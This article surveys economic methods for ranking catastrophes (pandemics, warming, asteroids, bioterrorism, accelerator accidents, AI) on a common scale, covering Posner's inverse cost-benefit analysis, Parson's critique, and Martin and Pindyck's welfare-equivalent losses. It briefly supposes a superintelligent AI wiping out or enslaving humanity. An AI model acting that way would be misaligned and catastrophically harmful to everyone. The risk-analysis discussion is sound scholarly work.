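# Economic frameworks for ranking climate change, pandemics, AI and other catastrophes on a common scale

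## What it takes to compare catastrophes in one unit

The economics of catastrophes is a branch of cost-benefit analysis that values very different disasters in one unit, usually a share of a society's consumption, so that a government can decide which to prevent and how much to spend. Officials routinely use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for roads, dams and safety rules. They estimate what a project will cost and what people would pay for its effects, and go ahead if the effects are worth more than the cost. This method is harder to apply to events that could kill millions of people or shrink a whole economy.

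Suppose a government faces a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, severe warming, nuclear terrorism and an AI disaster. The economist Charles Jones told Gilson (2026) that an AI disaster could come from somebody using AI to make something like a lethal engineered virus, or from a superintelligent system wiping out humanity, perhaps without malice. The government can act against all four threats by building vaccine factories, cutting emissions, searching every shipping container and paying for safety research, but it has to fund all of these by taxing one economy. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) point out in *Averting Catastrophes* that most societies would refuse to spend 60 or 80 percent of GDP on prevention, and none could spend 110 percent.

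To choose between threats, the government needs to estimate how likely each event is, how bad it would be, when it would come, and how much it would cost to prevent. Records supply decent figures for floods, storms and earthquakes. For nuclear terrorism or a new virus, most of the figures are somebody's judgement, and a formula can't correct them if they are wrong.

### How likely

Economists usually state the likelihood of a type of catastrophe as an arrival rate, λ, the average number of times it strikes per year. A rate of 0.02 means one event every fifty years on average. They typically assume that events follow a Poisson process, meaning that events strike at random and a recent one doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of no event in T years is then e^(−λT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λT). With λ = 0.02, the chance of at least one event in ten years is about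 18 percent.

Multiplying an annual rate of 0.02 by ten years gives 20 percent, the rounded figure that Martin and Pindyck quote for a pandemic. But 0.2 is the average number of pandemics in a decade. Some decades would have two or more, so fewer than 20 in 100 would have any. The difference hardly matters over ten years, but over fifty years multiplying gives 100 percent, when the correct chance is 63 percent.

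The formula also works in reverse, converting a forecast into a rate. The political scientist Graham Allison put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years at about 50 percent, which implies λ ≈ 0.07.

The assumption that events recur at a constant rate suits pandemics better than it suits some other threats. A climate catastrophe might happen only once, and Martin and Pindyck concede that its arrival rate probably rises over time. Because extinction cannot happen twice, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a single probability, 1 percent in his baseline case, which takes effect at the end of a ten-year period. This is equivalent to an annual arrival rate of about 0.001 for one decade and zero afterwards. Putting pandemics and AI in the same list requires a conversion of this kind.

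### How bad

The simplest measure of badness is the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage. If a catastrophe with an annual rate of λ = 0.02 would destroy 10 percent of consumption, the expected loss is 0.2 percent of consumption per year. This measure treats a 1 percent chance of losing half of all consumption as equal to a certain loss of 0.5 percent. Most people would much prefer the small certain loss, because losing a dollar hurts more when they have less.

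Economists use risk aversion, written η, to measure how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The standard utility function, which turns consumption C into a measure of wellbeing, is C^(1−η)/(1−η). An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), so with η = 2, halving a person's consumption makes the next dollar worth four times as much to them. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm of C instead. When η is above 1, the function gives negative numbers. This is harmless while everybody stays alive, since only comparisons matter and −1 is better than −2. Death is harder to handle, because treating it as zero consumption gives a utility of minus infinity.

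The effect of η on the gamble above is large:

| Risk aversion η | Certain sacrifice as bad as a 1% chance of losing half of consumption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.69% |
| 2 | 0.99% |
| 4 | 2.23% |

At η = 0 people care only about the average, so they would give up an amount equal to the expected loss. At η = 4 they would give up more than four times as much.

Sacrifices of this kind are the usual common unit. Willingness to pay (WTP), written w, is the largest share of consumption a society would give up, now and forever, to remove a risk. In Martin and Pindyck's smallest example, consumption is 1 today and will certainly fall by half at one later date unless society acts. With risk aversion η = 2 and no discounting, welfare if society does nothing is −1 today and −2 later, or −3 in total. If society gives up a share w at both dates to prevent the fall, its total welfare is −2/(1−w).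 These totals are equal when w is one third. The average loss over the two dates is only a quarter, and risk aversion accounts for the difference.

Economists have not settled on the right value of η. Martin and Pindyck report values between 2 and 5 from finance and macroeconomics, while Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, cite a range of 1 to 4 and a study of reported happiness that estimated it at just above 1. Choosing a value is hard partly because η represents dislike of risk, of inequality between people alive today, and of inequality between generations, and a person could sensibly want a different number for each. Martin and Pindyck treat η as something policymakers choose, so two governments with the same facts can arrive at different rankings.

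### Deaths

A pandemic may kill many people but barely change the survivors' incomes, so a scale built on consumption needs a way to count deaths. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. US agencies use figures of about that size. Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1 percent risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

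Most estimates of the VSL come from the choices people make about risk, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) report a range of 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, but warn against applying the measure beyond small changes in risk. A person would presumably pay far more than the VSL to escape certain death, if they had the money. Adding up the VSL across a nation also gives an implausible total. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth nearly 120 years of the country's GDP. Jones's 1 percent risk is already far above the yearly risks in most dangerous jobs, so his $100,000 figure extrapolates beyond the evidence. Martin and Pindyck also use the VSL, to convert deaths into a welfare-equivalent consumption loss, the fall in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as those deaths.

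### When, and at what cost

The weight given to a later catastrophe depends on the time preference rate, δ, which is the yearly rate at which an analyst discounts future wellbeing only because it comes later. At 2 percent, the rate in Martin and Pindyck's main calculations, wellbeing fifty years from now counts 37 percent as much as wellbeing today. At 1 percent, roughly what Jones assumes, it counts 61 percent as much. Some economists, including Nicholas Stern, argue on ethical grounds for a rate of zero.

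Economists discount future dollars faster than future wellbeing because they expect people to be richer later and to miss a dollar less. In the formula that Dietz and Hepburn use, the discount rate for consumption is δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. If δ and g are both 2 percent and η is 2, the rate is 6 percent, and a dollar of damage fifty years away counts for about five cents today. A higher η gives more weight to disasters that would leave people poor but less to modest losses for rich descendants, so its overall effect depends on the catastrophe.

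The cost of averting a catastrophe, written τ, is the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for removing the risk. If society faces only one catastrophe, it should act if w exceeds τ. Jones instead considers spending that lasts only as long as the period of danger, about a decade. Under the values of δ, η and g just given, a 3 percent tax for ten years reduces society's wellbeing about as much as a permanent 1 percent tax. Comparing Jones's percentages with Martin and Pindyck's without adjusting them therefore makes preventing an AI disaster look about three times as expensive as it is.

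### Why the method works for a dam

Suppose a country with a $30 trillion economy considers building a dam that would prevent $100 million of flood damage, or about 0.0003 percent of one year's output. The dam is too small to change how much a dollar is worth to the country's citizens, or to affect the case for building a bridge in the next province. Economists call such a project marginal, and they can evaluate it by adding up dollars, without using utility functions.

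A non-marginal project is so large that it changes total consumption, and with it the value of every other project. Dietz and Hepburn make the boundary between marginal and non-marginal projects precise. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis values each dollar of a change in consumption at what a dollar is worth today, which amounts to replacing the curved utility function with a straight line. The two nearly coincide for small changes. For a one-off gain of 10 percent of consumption under logarithmic utility, the line overstates the benefit by about 5 percent. For losses, the error is in the opposite direction and grows quickly with risk aversion (η). If a catastrophe takes away 20 percent of consumption, the line understates the harm by a fifth at η = 2 and by more than a third at η = 4.

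Paying for prevention has the same effect on the cost side. If a society taxes away 30 percent of its consumption to remove one danger, then at η = 2 each further dollar of tax reduces welfare about twice as much as the first dollar did. A second programme that looked worthwhile alone may no longer be, which is why Martin and Pindyck reject judging catastrophes one by one. Many small projects together can cause the same problem, and so can a single dam in a small economy. Dietz and Hepburn use the Nam Theun II hydroelectric project in Laos as one of their two test cases. The effect depends on the size of the project relative to the economy that pays for it and benefits from it.

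Economists knew about this limit long before anyone applied it to pandemics or AI. In 1972 Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin wrote guidelines on project evaluation for the United Nations. They admitted that they had tacitly assumed projects were small, and wondered whether an evaluator who ignored this would make "serious errors". They tried a rough calculation with the utility function −10,000/C, which is the standard function at η = 2 in different units. In their 1974 manual for developing countries, Ian Little and James Mirrlees made the related point that a planner has to know where the economy is heading before valuing a first step. Neither book took this much further.

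Little and Mirrlees (1990), in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On*, restated another part of their method, which adjusts a project's value for uncertainty only to the extent that its returns move with national income. They suggest a risk aversion of 2. The adjustment raises the value of a project whose returns come when the country is poor. For a defence that is worth something only in the one year in fifty when national income drops by 20 percent, their rule gives a value about 40 percent above that of a steady project with the same average return. The full utility function, which their rule approximates with a straight line, gives a value about 55 percent higher. They expected the adjustment to be small for most projects because national income does not usually vary much, but in a catastrophe it does.

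### The line of work

Economic writing on catastrophe goes back at least to Cropper (1976), who defined a catastrophe in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* as an unforeseen event that cuts consumption to zero, temporarily or permanently. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit reasoning to a range of disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme warming is more likely than conventional estimates allow, because the probabilities of very bad outcomes fall slowly as the outcomes get worse. Most climate economists nevertheless kept studying climate change by itself. Martin and Pindyck believed their 2015 paper was the first on how to select among a set of large projects, and they added deaths to the framework in a second paper, circulated in 2019 and published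 in 2021. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher government spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, without any appeal to the distant future. Jones takes a similar approach to AI in his 2025 paper. He says his framework would work equally well for asteroids or climate change, but he works out the numbers only for AI.

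## Posner's cost-benefit survey of four catastrophes

Of these works, Posner's 2004 book was the first to compare several very different catastrophes in dollar terms. Posner was a founder of the economic analysis of law, a school better known for criticising regulation than for calling for it. He gathered what scientists had written about ways the world might end, made his own guesses where there were no measurements, and concluded that the United States was doing too little. He restated the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In *The Big One*, a long review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Edward Parson (2007) accepted most of Posner's conclusions but rejected most of his method.

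### The catastrophes he left out

Posner sorted catastrophes by cause. His opening chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, covers natural disasters, scientific accidents, other unintended results of human activity, and deliberate attacks. He studied one case of each kind closely: a large asteroid, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt global warming, and bioterrorism. He quickly dismissed most of the others as too small or too far off.

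Jonathan Wiener (2005), in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, notes that Posner reserved the word "catastrophe" for events that threaten all human survival. Earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of species were too small to qualify. The 1918 influenza was also excluded, although it killed 20 to 40 million people.

Posner's own figures make this hard to defend. At the $2 million per life he uses in one of his asteroid cases, 30 million deaths would cost $60 trillion, nearly as much as the $67 trillion he attributes to abrupt warming, which he kept. If a pandemic on the 1918 scale came once a century, the expected loss would be $600 billion a year. Posner also wavered. In his opening chapter he calls the 1918 flu a reminder that "nature may yet do us in". Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a commentary that shares passages with his 2008 chapter,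 lists natural epidemics among the catastrophic risks.

Posner left superintelligent machines and self-replicating nanomachines out of his calculations because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance before they became real threats. He did describe the danger, and the Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours* quotes him on "superintelligent robots" that might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us".

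Posner explains his calm about distant dangers in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*. He argues that science is advancing so fast that the total risk will be greater several decades from now than it is today, so "there is time to prepare", provided that people begin. This is a reason to start work on AI early rather than to leave it out of the cost-benefit analysis. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed by how little attention the book gave to AI, and Posner's 2008 chapter does not mention it at all.

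Posner also tried to explain why governments neglect rare disasters. A once-in-a-century disaster will probably not strike while today's politicians are in office, so they risk little by ignoring it. Officials have limited attention and ignore risks below some threshold. Small countries wait for large ones to pay. In a 2005 talk summarised in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he added an "imagination cost", meaning that most people find these hazards too weird to take seriously.

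### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

When Posner has a probability, he uses standard cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a tsunami like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century on average, or 2,500 a year. A warning system is worth having if it costs less per year than the value of the lives it would save in an average year. Moving whole populations away from the coast usually fails this test. Posner (2006) points out in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that the annual cost of protection has to be compared with the annual expected loss, not with the full loss from a single tsunami.

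For bioterrorism and abrupt warming nobody has a reliable probability, so Posner turns the calculation round. If the expected cost is C = PL, where P is the probability and L the loss, an analyst who knows C and L can find P:

1. Take the amount the government spends each year against the catastrophe, and call it C.
2. Estimate the loss L if the catastrophe happened.
3. Divide C by L to get the yearly probability that the spending implies.
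4. Compare this with any independent estimate. If the implied probability is far too low, the government may be spending too little.

Spending of $1 billion a year against a loss of $100 billion implies a probability of 1 percent.

Posner likens this to inferring a probability from an insurance premium, but spending on prevention is different from buying insurance. If a fair insurer charges $1,000 a year to cover a $100,000 house, it must put the yearly chance of losing the house at about 1 percent, because it would have to pay for the whole loss. A government that spends money on prevention gets a lower probability of disaster rather than compensation for the loss, and the size of the reduction depends on how effective the spending is.

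Parson traces the method to the Hand rule, which comes from the 1947 negligence case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is liable for failing to take a precaution if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Posner showed in 1972 that this rule leads people to take the right amount of care if they compare each extra dollar of precaution with the extra harm it prevents. His inverse method compares totals. He acknowledges this in the 2008 chapter, where he calls the result "just a clue". In his example, the first $1 billion of prevention might reduce a disaster's expected cost from $10 billion to $500 million, so spending another $1 billion to remove the rest would be a bad investment.

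Parson states the condition under which comparing totals gives the right answer. Let E be spending, and suppose that the probability falls as spending rises according to P = kE^(−a). The elasticity a measures how well the money works: 1 percent more spending lowers the probability by about a percent. Society wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected loss, E + kE^(−a)L. At the minimum, the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, so

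akE^(−a−1)L = 1.

Because kE^(−a) is P, this simplifies to E/L = aP. At the best level of spending, Posner's ratio is the probability multiplied by a. The two are equal only when a is 1, which means that doubling the budget halves the risk. If a is 0.1, doubling the budget lowers the risk by only 7 percent. A government that spends exactly the right amount would then have an implied probability one tenth of the true one, and would wrongly be judged negligent under Posner's test.

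If the true probability is 100 times the implied one, the same formula implies that spending should rise by a factor of (100a)^(1/(1+a)). This is ten if a is 1, about eight if a is 0.1, and one, meaning no change, if a is 0.01. So a hundredfold gap is decent evidence of underspending unless prevention hardly works at all, but a tenfold gap implies no increase once a falls to 0.1. Parson tolerates the method as a rule of thumb because Posner uses it only to compare numbers that are far apart. It can still fail badly at the extremes. For example, if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however terrible the loss.

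C/L is more safely read as the smallest cut in the yearly probability that would make the spending worthwhile, whatever the initial probability. For the cases in which Posner used the inverse method, the last column of this table uses that reading to show the share of the remaining risk that a second budget of the same size would have to remove to pay for itself. The spending figures date from the early 2000s.

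| Catastrophe | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Independent estimate | Share of risk a second budget must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 75 million | half |
| 2 km asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 | 0.03% |
| Abrupt warming | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | a quarter |
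| Bioterrorism | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 or more | 2% or less |

On these figures, the case for spending more is strongest for asteroids, fairly strong for bioterrorism and doubtful for warming. But the estimates for warming and bioterrorism are Parson's rough judgements, and each loss figure depends on choices he disputes.

### Asteroids and the price of a life

Of the four risks, only asteroid strikes have an objective probability, because astronomers can track asteroids and count the craters left by earlier impacts. An asteroid ten kilometres wide strikes every 50 to 100 million years. It would kill most or all people through fire, shock waves, tsunamis and several years of blocked sunlight. NASA was spending about $4 million a year, out of a budget of more than $10 billion, on mapping dangerous asteroids.

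To value extinction, Posner counted the 6 billion people then alive, added another 6 billion to represent future generations, and priced each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. Dividing the $4 million in spending by this total gives odds of about 1 in 150 million. That is within a factor of two of the real odds, so the spending looks about right.

The answer changes for a two-kilometre asteroid, which Posner assumed would kill 1.5 billion people. This time he priced each life at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion. The implied probability is 1 in 750 million, but the estimated probability is 3,000 times higher, at 1 in 250,000. Averaged over time, asteroids of this size would also kill about 6,000 people a year, compared with 80 for the larger ones.

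Strangely, these prices make a two-kilometre asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity five times as costly as a ten-kilometre asteroid that kills everybody and prevents all their descendants. This is because Posner cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold, from the usual rich-country figure of several million dollars to $50,000, whenever the yearly risk of death is below one in a million. Only the ten-kilometre asteroid falls below that threshold.

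People naturally pay less to remove a smaller risk. Posner's cut is a further reduction, in the amount they pay per unit of risk, and Parson rejects all three of his arguments for it:

- Posner says that studies of risky choices do not cover such tiny risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, since the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, and that missing evidence does not support a lower value.
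- Posner says that people ignore very small risks. They often do, but they also overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, as Posner himself acknowledges a few paragraphs later.
- Posner says that people's willingness to pay behaves oddly when risks are large, so it may also behave oddly when they are tiny. But the standard theory predicts the odd behaviour at large risks, and it also predicts a constant value of life below a risk of roughly one in a thousand.

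According to Wiener, Posner knew that economic theory did not support the lower value, and adopted it to show that precautions are worth their cost even when lives are valued very low. Arguing from unfavourable assumptions in this way is reasonable, and Parson agrees that a normal value would only strengthen the conclusion. But the low value undermines the comparison between catastrophes. At $2 million a life, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion. The implied probability of the large asteroid would then be 1 in 6 billion, some 80 times too low, and the finding that spending was about right would no longer hold.

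Posner supported two proposals for new telescopes to find and track threatening objects. Parson finds the case for more spending persuasive, and adds that nobody was then working on a way to deflect an asteroid. The calculation cannot be used to estimate the value of telescopes or deflection, because it contains no information on what either would achieve.

### Abrupt warming

Posner was not very worried about gradual warming. He expected scientists to develop cheap clean energy, or ways of capturing carbon dioxide, before the worst effects arrived late in the century. He cited an estimate that the damage through 2105 had a present value of $4 trillion, and treated this as small enough to neglect. Parson objects that Posner misread the estimate, which did not cover gradual damage alone. About half of it represented what people would pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of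 22 to 44 percent of GDP.

Posner worried about a sudden jump in temperature. About 11,000 years ago, at the end of a cold period called the Younger Dryas, temperatures rose by about 14°F in roughly a decade. He supposed that a similar change today would permanently lower GDP by 20 percent. With American GDP at about $10 trillion, this is a loss of $2 trillion a year. The present value of a permanent yearly loss is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so at 3 percent the total is $67 trillion.

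Posner put federal spending on the problem at $1.7 billion, which implies a yearly probability of 1 in 39,000. His book gave 1 in 388,000, an arithmetic error that made the underspending look ten times worse than it was. He repeated the wrong figure in a March 2005 talk, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*. Parson caught the error in 2007.

Parson makes two further corrections. Posner counted spending on climate science but left out about $3 billion a year for energy technology, and he assumed that the disaster would strike at once, when it would more likely come decades later. Together, these corrections raise the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000 a year. From surveys of experts and evidence of past abrupt changes, Parson estimated a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and several percent over the century. That is between 1 in 100,000 and a few in 10,000 a year,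 a range that includes the corrected figure. American spending might have been about right, or it might have needed to rise as much as tenfold.

Risk aversion changes this only modestly. At η = 2, adding up dollars understates a 20 percent loss by a fifth, so the $67 trillion becomes about $83 trillion, and 1 in 39,000 becomes 1 in 49,000.

An economy growing at 2 percent a year would make up a 20 percent loss of GDP in eleven years, and Parson wonders how an event of this size passed Posner's own test for a catastrophe. Posner's four cases range from that loss, through the end of advanced civilisation, to the destruction of the Earth. Parson would set the threshold at the end of advanced civilisation. By that standard climate change might not belong on the list, although he doubts that anyone could rule out a civilisation-ending change in climate at the minute probabilities that Posner accepts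 for accelerators. He adds that for warming and bioterrorism, moderate disasters are much more likely than extreme ones and could account for most of the expected loss.

In 2008 Posner wrote that nobody can assign a probability to abrupt warming. Without a probability for comparison, the last step of the inverse method cannot work, so the chapter argues instead from the value of keeping options open. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that warming will cause a $1 trillion loss in 2024, and that $500 billion of emission controls would prevent it. Suppose also that everyone will learn in 2014 whether the loss is coming, and that controls imposed then would still work. Waiting is better than spending the $500 billion at once. At a 3 percent discount rate, $500 billion spent ten years from now has a present value of $372 billion, and there is a 30 percent chance that it will never be needed,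 so the expected cost of waiting is $260 billion.

Now suppose that modest controls costing $100 billion today would speed up new technology enough to halve the expected later cost, from $260 billion to $130 billion. The total would be $230 billion, which is $30 billion less than the cost of waiting. (Posner's chapter discounts incorrectly and gives the later costs as $297.5 billion and $170 billion, but the conclusion is the same.) The case for acting early is even stronger if an abrupt change might come before 2014.

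For this reason Posner recommends a heavy tax on emissions, mainly to push industry into inventing substitutes for fossil fuels. Parson thinks the policy is roughly right but says Posner's argument for it adds nothing to the debate. Posner does not say how large the tax should be. He also ignores existing estimates that stabilising carbon dioxide at twice its preindustrial level would cost between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of future GDP.

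### Bioterrorism

Posner supposed that the worst plausible attack would kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the loss is $700 trillion. He raised this to $1 quadrillion because the death of a third of the population would do much further damage. The government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which implies an annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought this much too low but never gave his own estimate. Parson guessed between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, which is 50 to 5,000 times the implied probability.

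Reason's article objects that Posner counted only $2 billion, leaving out intelligence work and military operations that also disrupt terrorists, and medical research and better communications that would help to contain an outbreak. The article guesses that including all this spending implies a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, those odds correspond to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. The upper figure exceeds the entire American defence budget at the time, but the objection is still a good one because the implied probability depends on which spending the analyst counts. Posner notes that the $2 billion also guards against smaller attacks, so only part of it belongs in the calculation, which lowers the implied probability. Analysts can avoid this difficulty by asking what the next $2 billion would achieve.

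In the 2008 chapter, Posner imagines that existing spending has already lowered the yearly probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The remaining expected loss is $100 billion a year, but further spending might reduce it very little or not at all. Further spending could even do harm, because each additional scientist, technician or guard who works with lethal pathogens could misuse them.

The main drawback of many measures Posner favoured is a loss of freedom rather than expense. They include controls on biological research, limits on publishing dangerous findings, and stronger police powers. He did not put a dollar value on the lost freedom, and he left existing restrictions out of his figure for what society was already spending. If an analyst assumed that Americans regarded a set of restrictions as equivalent to losing $50 billion a year, the restrictions would have to lower the yearly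 probability of the attack by at least 1 in 20,000 to be worthwhile. But people who disagree about the restrictions would disagree about the $50 billion for the same reasons, so the calculation would not bring them closer to agreement.

Posner argued that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm. Parson has some sympathy with this view and thinks some new limits on civil and scientific freedom may be justified. But he faults Posner for overlooking that advocates of security had not shown they could be trusted to respect liberty. Some of the evidence on what works would also have to stay secret, which makes it hard to design a process both camps would accept.

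### The particle accelerator

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes heavy atomic nuclei together to study the early universe. Some physicists had suggested that a collision might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If the clump were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract nearby nuclei and convert them into more of itself. If it remained stable and negative as it grew, this would continue until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Most experts regard each of these conditions as highly unlikely.

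The inverse method is little help here because almost nobody was spending money to prevent the accident, and zero spending implies zero probability, whatever the danger. So Posner did an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The collider cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, or $1.7 billion over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate. He valued the research at $250 million a year, which he called a "wild guess". This gives the project a net gain of about $400 million.

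Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year that the collider would cause it. The expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. Subtracting this from the $400 million gain leaves a net loss of $100 million, so the collider fails the cost-benefit test.

The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. The following table gives the yearly research benefit that the collider would need in order to break even:

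| Value of a life | Yearly probability of disaster | Expected loss per year | Research benefit needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | zero | none | $200 million |
| $50,000 | 1 in 500 million | $1.2 million | $202 million |
| $2 million | 1 in 500 million | $48 million | $248 million |
| $50,000 | 1 in 10 million | $60 million | $260 million |
| $2 million | 1 in 10 million | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion |

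Posner's guess of $250 million falls in the middle of this range. (Parson says that with the 1-in-500-million figure the collider would be worth funding if its benefits were at least $190 million. This must be a slip, since adding a danger cannot lower the benefit needed below $200 million.) Posner wrote that the benefits were probably lower than his guess, and perhaps close to zero. He saw the research as satisfying physicists' curiosity at the taxpayer's expense, and thought that with benefits so doubtful even a slight risk was a compelling reason to stop funding it. If the benefits are below $200 million, however, the project fails the cost-benefit test even if strangelets pose no risk.

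The probability is the weakest part of Posner's calculation. A team associated with CERN, the European laboratory, had put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, and a draft of Brookhaven's own assessment put it at no more than 1 in 5 million. Both teams reasoned from the survival of the Moon and other bodies that cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. Such evidence can only set an upper limit, and the true probability may be far lower or zero. Posner picked a number between the two limits as his best guess. When The Harvard Crimson asked experimental physicists at Harvard whether his calculation was on target, they all said no. Parson reports that later theoretical work made the accident look even less likely.

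The physicists' upper limits on the risk are still less reassuring than they sound. Even the CERN team's limit, multiplied by 6 billion people, allows for 12 expected deaths a year, and a laboratory that expected to kill that many people would be asked to justify its work. Posner was right that the official assessment should have weighed the risk against the benefits of the research.

Parson doubts that such numbers could ever settle the matter. The only way to remove the risk is to give up the research, so the decision depends on how much a society values knowledge and exploration compared with restraint. People hold deep, opposing convictions about this, and he thinks they mostly produce the figures to support a choice they have already made.

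### Whether one method can cover all four

Parson agrees that the four risks are real, that they receive too little attention for their severity, and that there is a good case for doing more about each. He also welcomes a prominent conservative calling for public spending, emission controls and new international agencies. But he denies that Posner found a common method. Posner applied the inverse calculation to very different degrees of disaster, and he based his recommendations on arguments specific to each case: telescopes for asteroids, the incentive effects of a tax for warming, and the balance of liberty and security for terrorism.

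Parson believes that a more careful cost-benefit analysis could work for asteroids and climate change, where the task is to buy safety at a reasonable price. He thinks it would fail for particle accelerators and terrorism, partly because individuals can't choose how much of these risks to bear. That reason is weak, since they can't choose their own level of asteroid protection either. His better reason is that people disagree about what kind of society they want. Adding up what each person would pay doesn't resolve that disagreement, although it may still show how much safety a society gives up to keep a particular freedom.

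Other reviewers were divided on the same point. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling, in a review that Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005) excerpts, thought the book would split neatly into a very good book on catastrophic risks and the limits of fashionable analytical methods, and a disappointing one that clings to those methods. Graham Allison, in a *Washington Post* review that Complete Review's *Catastrophe* quotes, called Posner's assumptions "heroic but arbitrary".

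The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was friendlier to Posner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005), he valued Posner's demonstration that cost-benefit analysis, which its critics see as an excuse for doing nothing, can support strong regulation. Sunstein argued that regulators are guessing unless they have some idea of costs and benefits. He disagreed with Posner about cases where nobody can assign a probability, suggesting that regulators might then do better to guard against the worst case. But all four of Posner's catastrophes have a terrible worst case, so regulators cannot use this advice to decide which to deal with first.

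Posner did not always follow his own method. In an online discussion in late 2005, a reader said he was probably more likely to be killed by a car than by a terrorist, and Posner asked how he could know that. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) took this reply as a sign that Posner no longer believed probabilistic analysis could handle radical uncertainty, the situation he had designed the inverse method for.

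Wiener's objections would remain even if every number were right. Analysts who consider lower probabilities have more disasters to assess, and Posner gives no rule for where to stop. Preventing one catastrophe may also cause another, a problem Posner mentions briefly. An attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth, and a carbon tax could encourage new energy sources with small catastrophic risks of their own. Wiener wants governments to weigh all the risks together and look for measures that reduce several at once.

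## Counting deaths and lost income in the same unit

A severe pandemic mainly kills people, while most economists model severe warming mainly as a loss of income. To rank the two, a government needs a common unit for deaths and lost income. Posner used dollars, putting a price on each life, but adding up dollars is misleading for losses this large. In their second paper, Martin and Pindyck instead convert deaths into a fall in everyone's consumption, so that one utility function covers both kinds of damage.

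### From one death to a national loss

Martin and Pindyck write the VSL as s times a person's lifetime consumption. They mostly use s = 7, roughly the average in the studies they cite. Americans consumed about $41,000 each in 2017. Martin and Pindyck multiply this by 40 to get lifetime consumption of about $1.6 million, so s = 7 means a VSL of about $11 million.

The harder step is to assign death a finite utility, since treating it as zero consumption would make it infinitely bad. Many economists, including Robert Hall and Charles Jones in a 2007 study of health spending, set the utility of death to zero and add a constant to the utility of the living to keep it positive. Martin and Pindyck leave the utility function unchanged and choose the utility of death that reproduces the value of a statistical life (VSL).

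For a small risk, the VSL equals the utility a person would lose by dying, divided by the utility of one extra dollar. With consumption scaled to 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1, so dying must cost s units of utility. At η = 2, utility is −1/C. A living person has a utility of −1, and with s = 7 a dead person has −8. A living person would also have −8 if their consumption fell to one eighth, so a death is as bad as losing 87.5 percent of that person's consumption. In general, death is equivalent to a fall in consumption to the fraction

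ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η)).

With s = 7, ε is 0.125 at η = 2, 0.26 at η = 3 and 0.36 at η = 4. (Martin and Pindyck print 0.27 and 0.42 for the last two, which do not follow from their formula.) ε rises with risk aversion because the VSL fixes the utility lost at s, and a more risk-averse person loses that much utility from a smaller cut in consumption.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the population dies and the survivors consume as much as before. At η = 2, average utility falls from −1 to 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−8) = −1.35. Everyone would have a utility of −1.35 if consumption fell to 1/1.35, or 74 percent of its old level. The deaths are therefore as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. When a share φ of the population dies, the welfare-equivalent consumption loss is

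1 − [1 + sφ(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η)).

At η = 4, the same 5 percent death rate gives a loss of 21 percent. The table shows other cases, all with s = 7.

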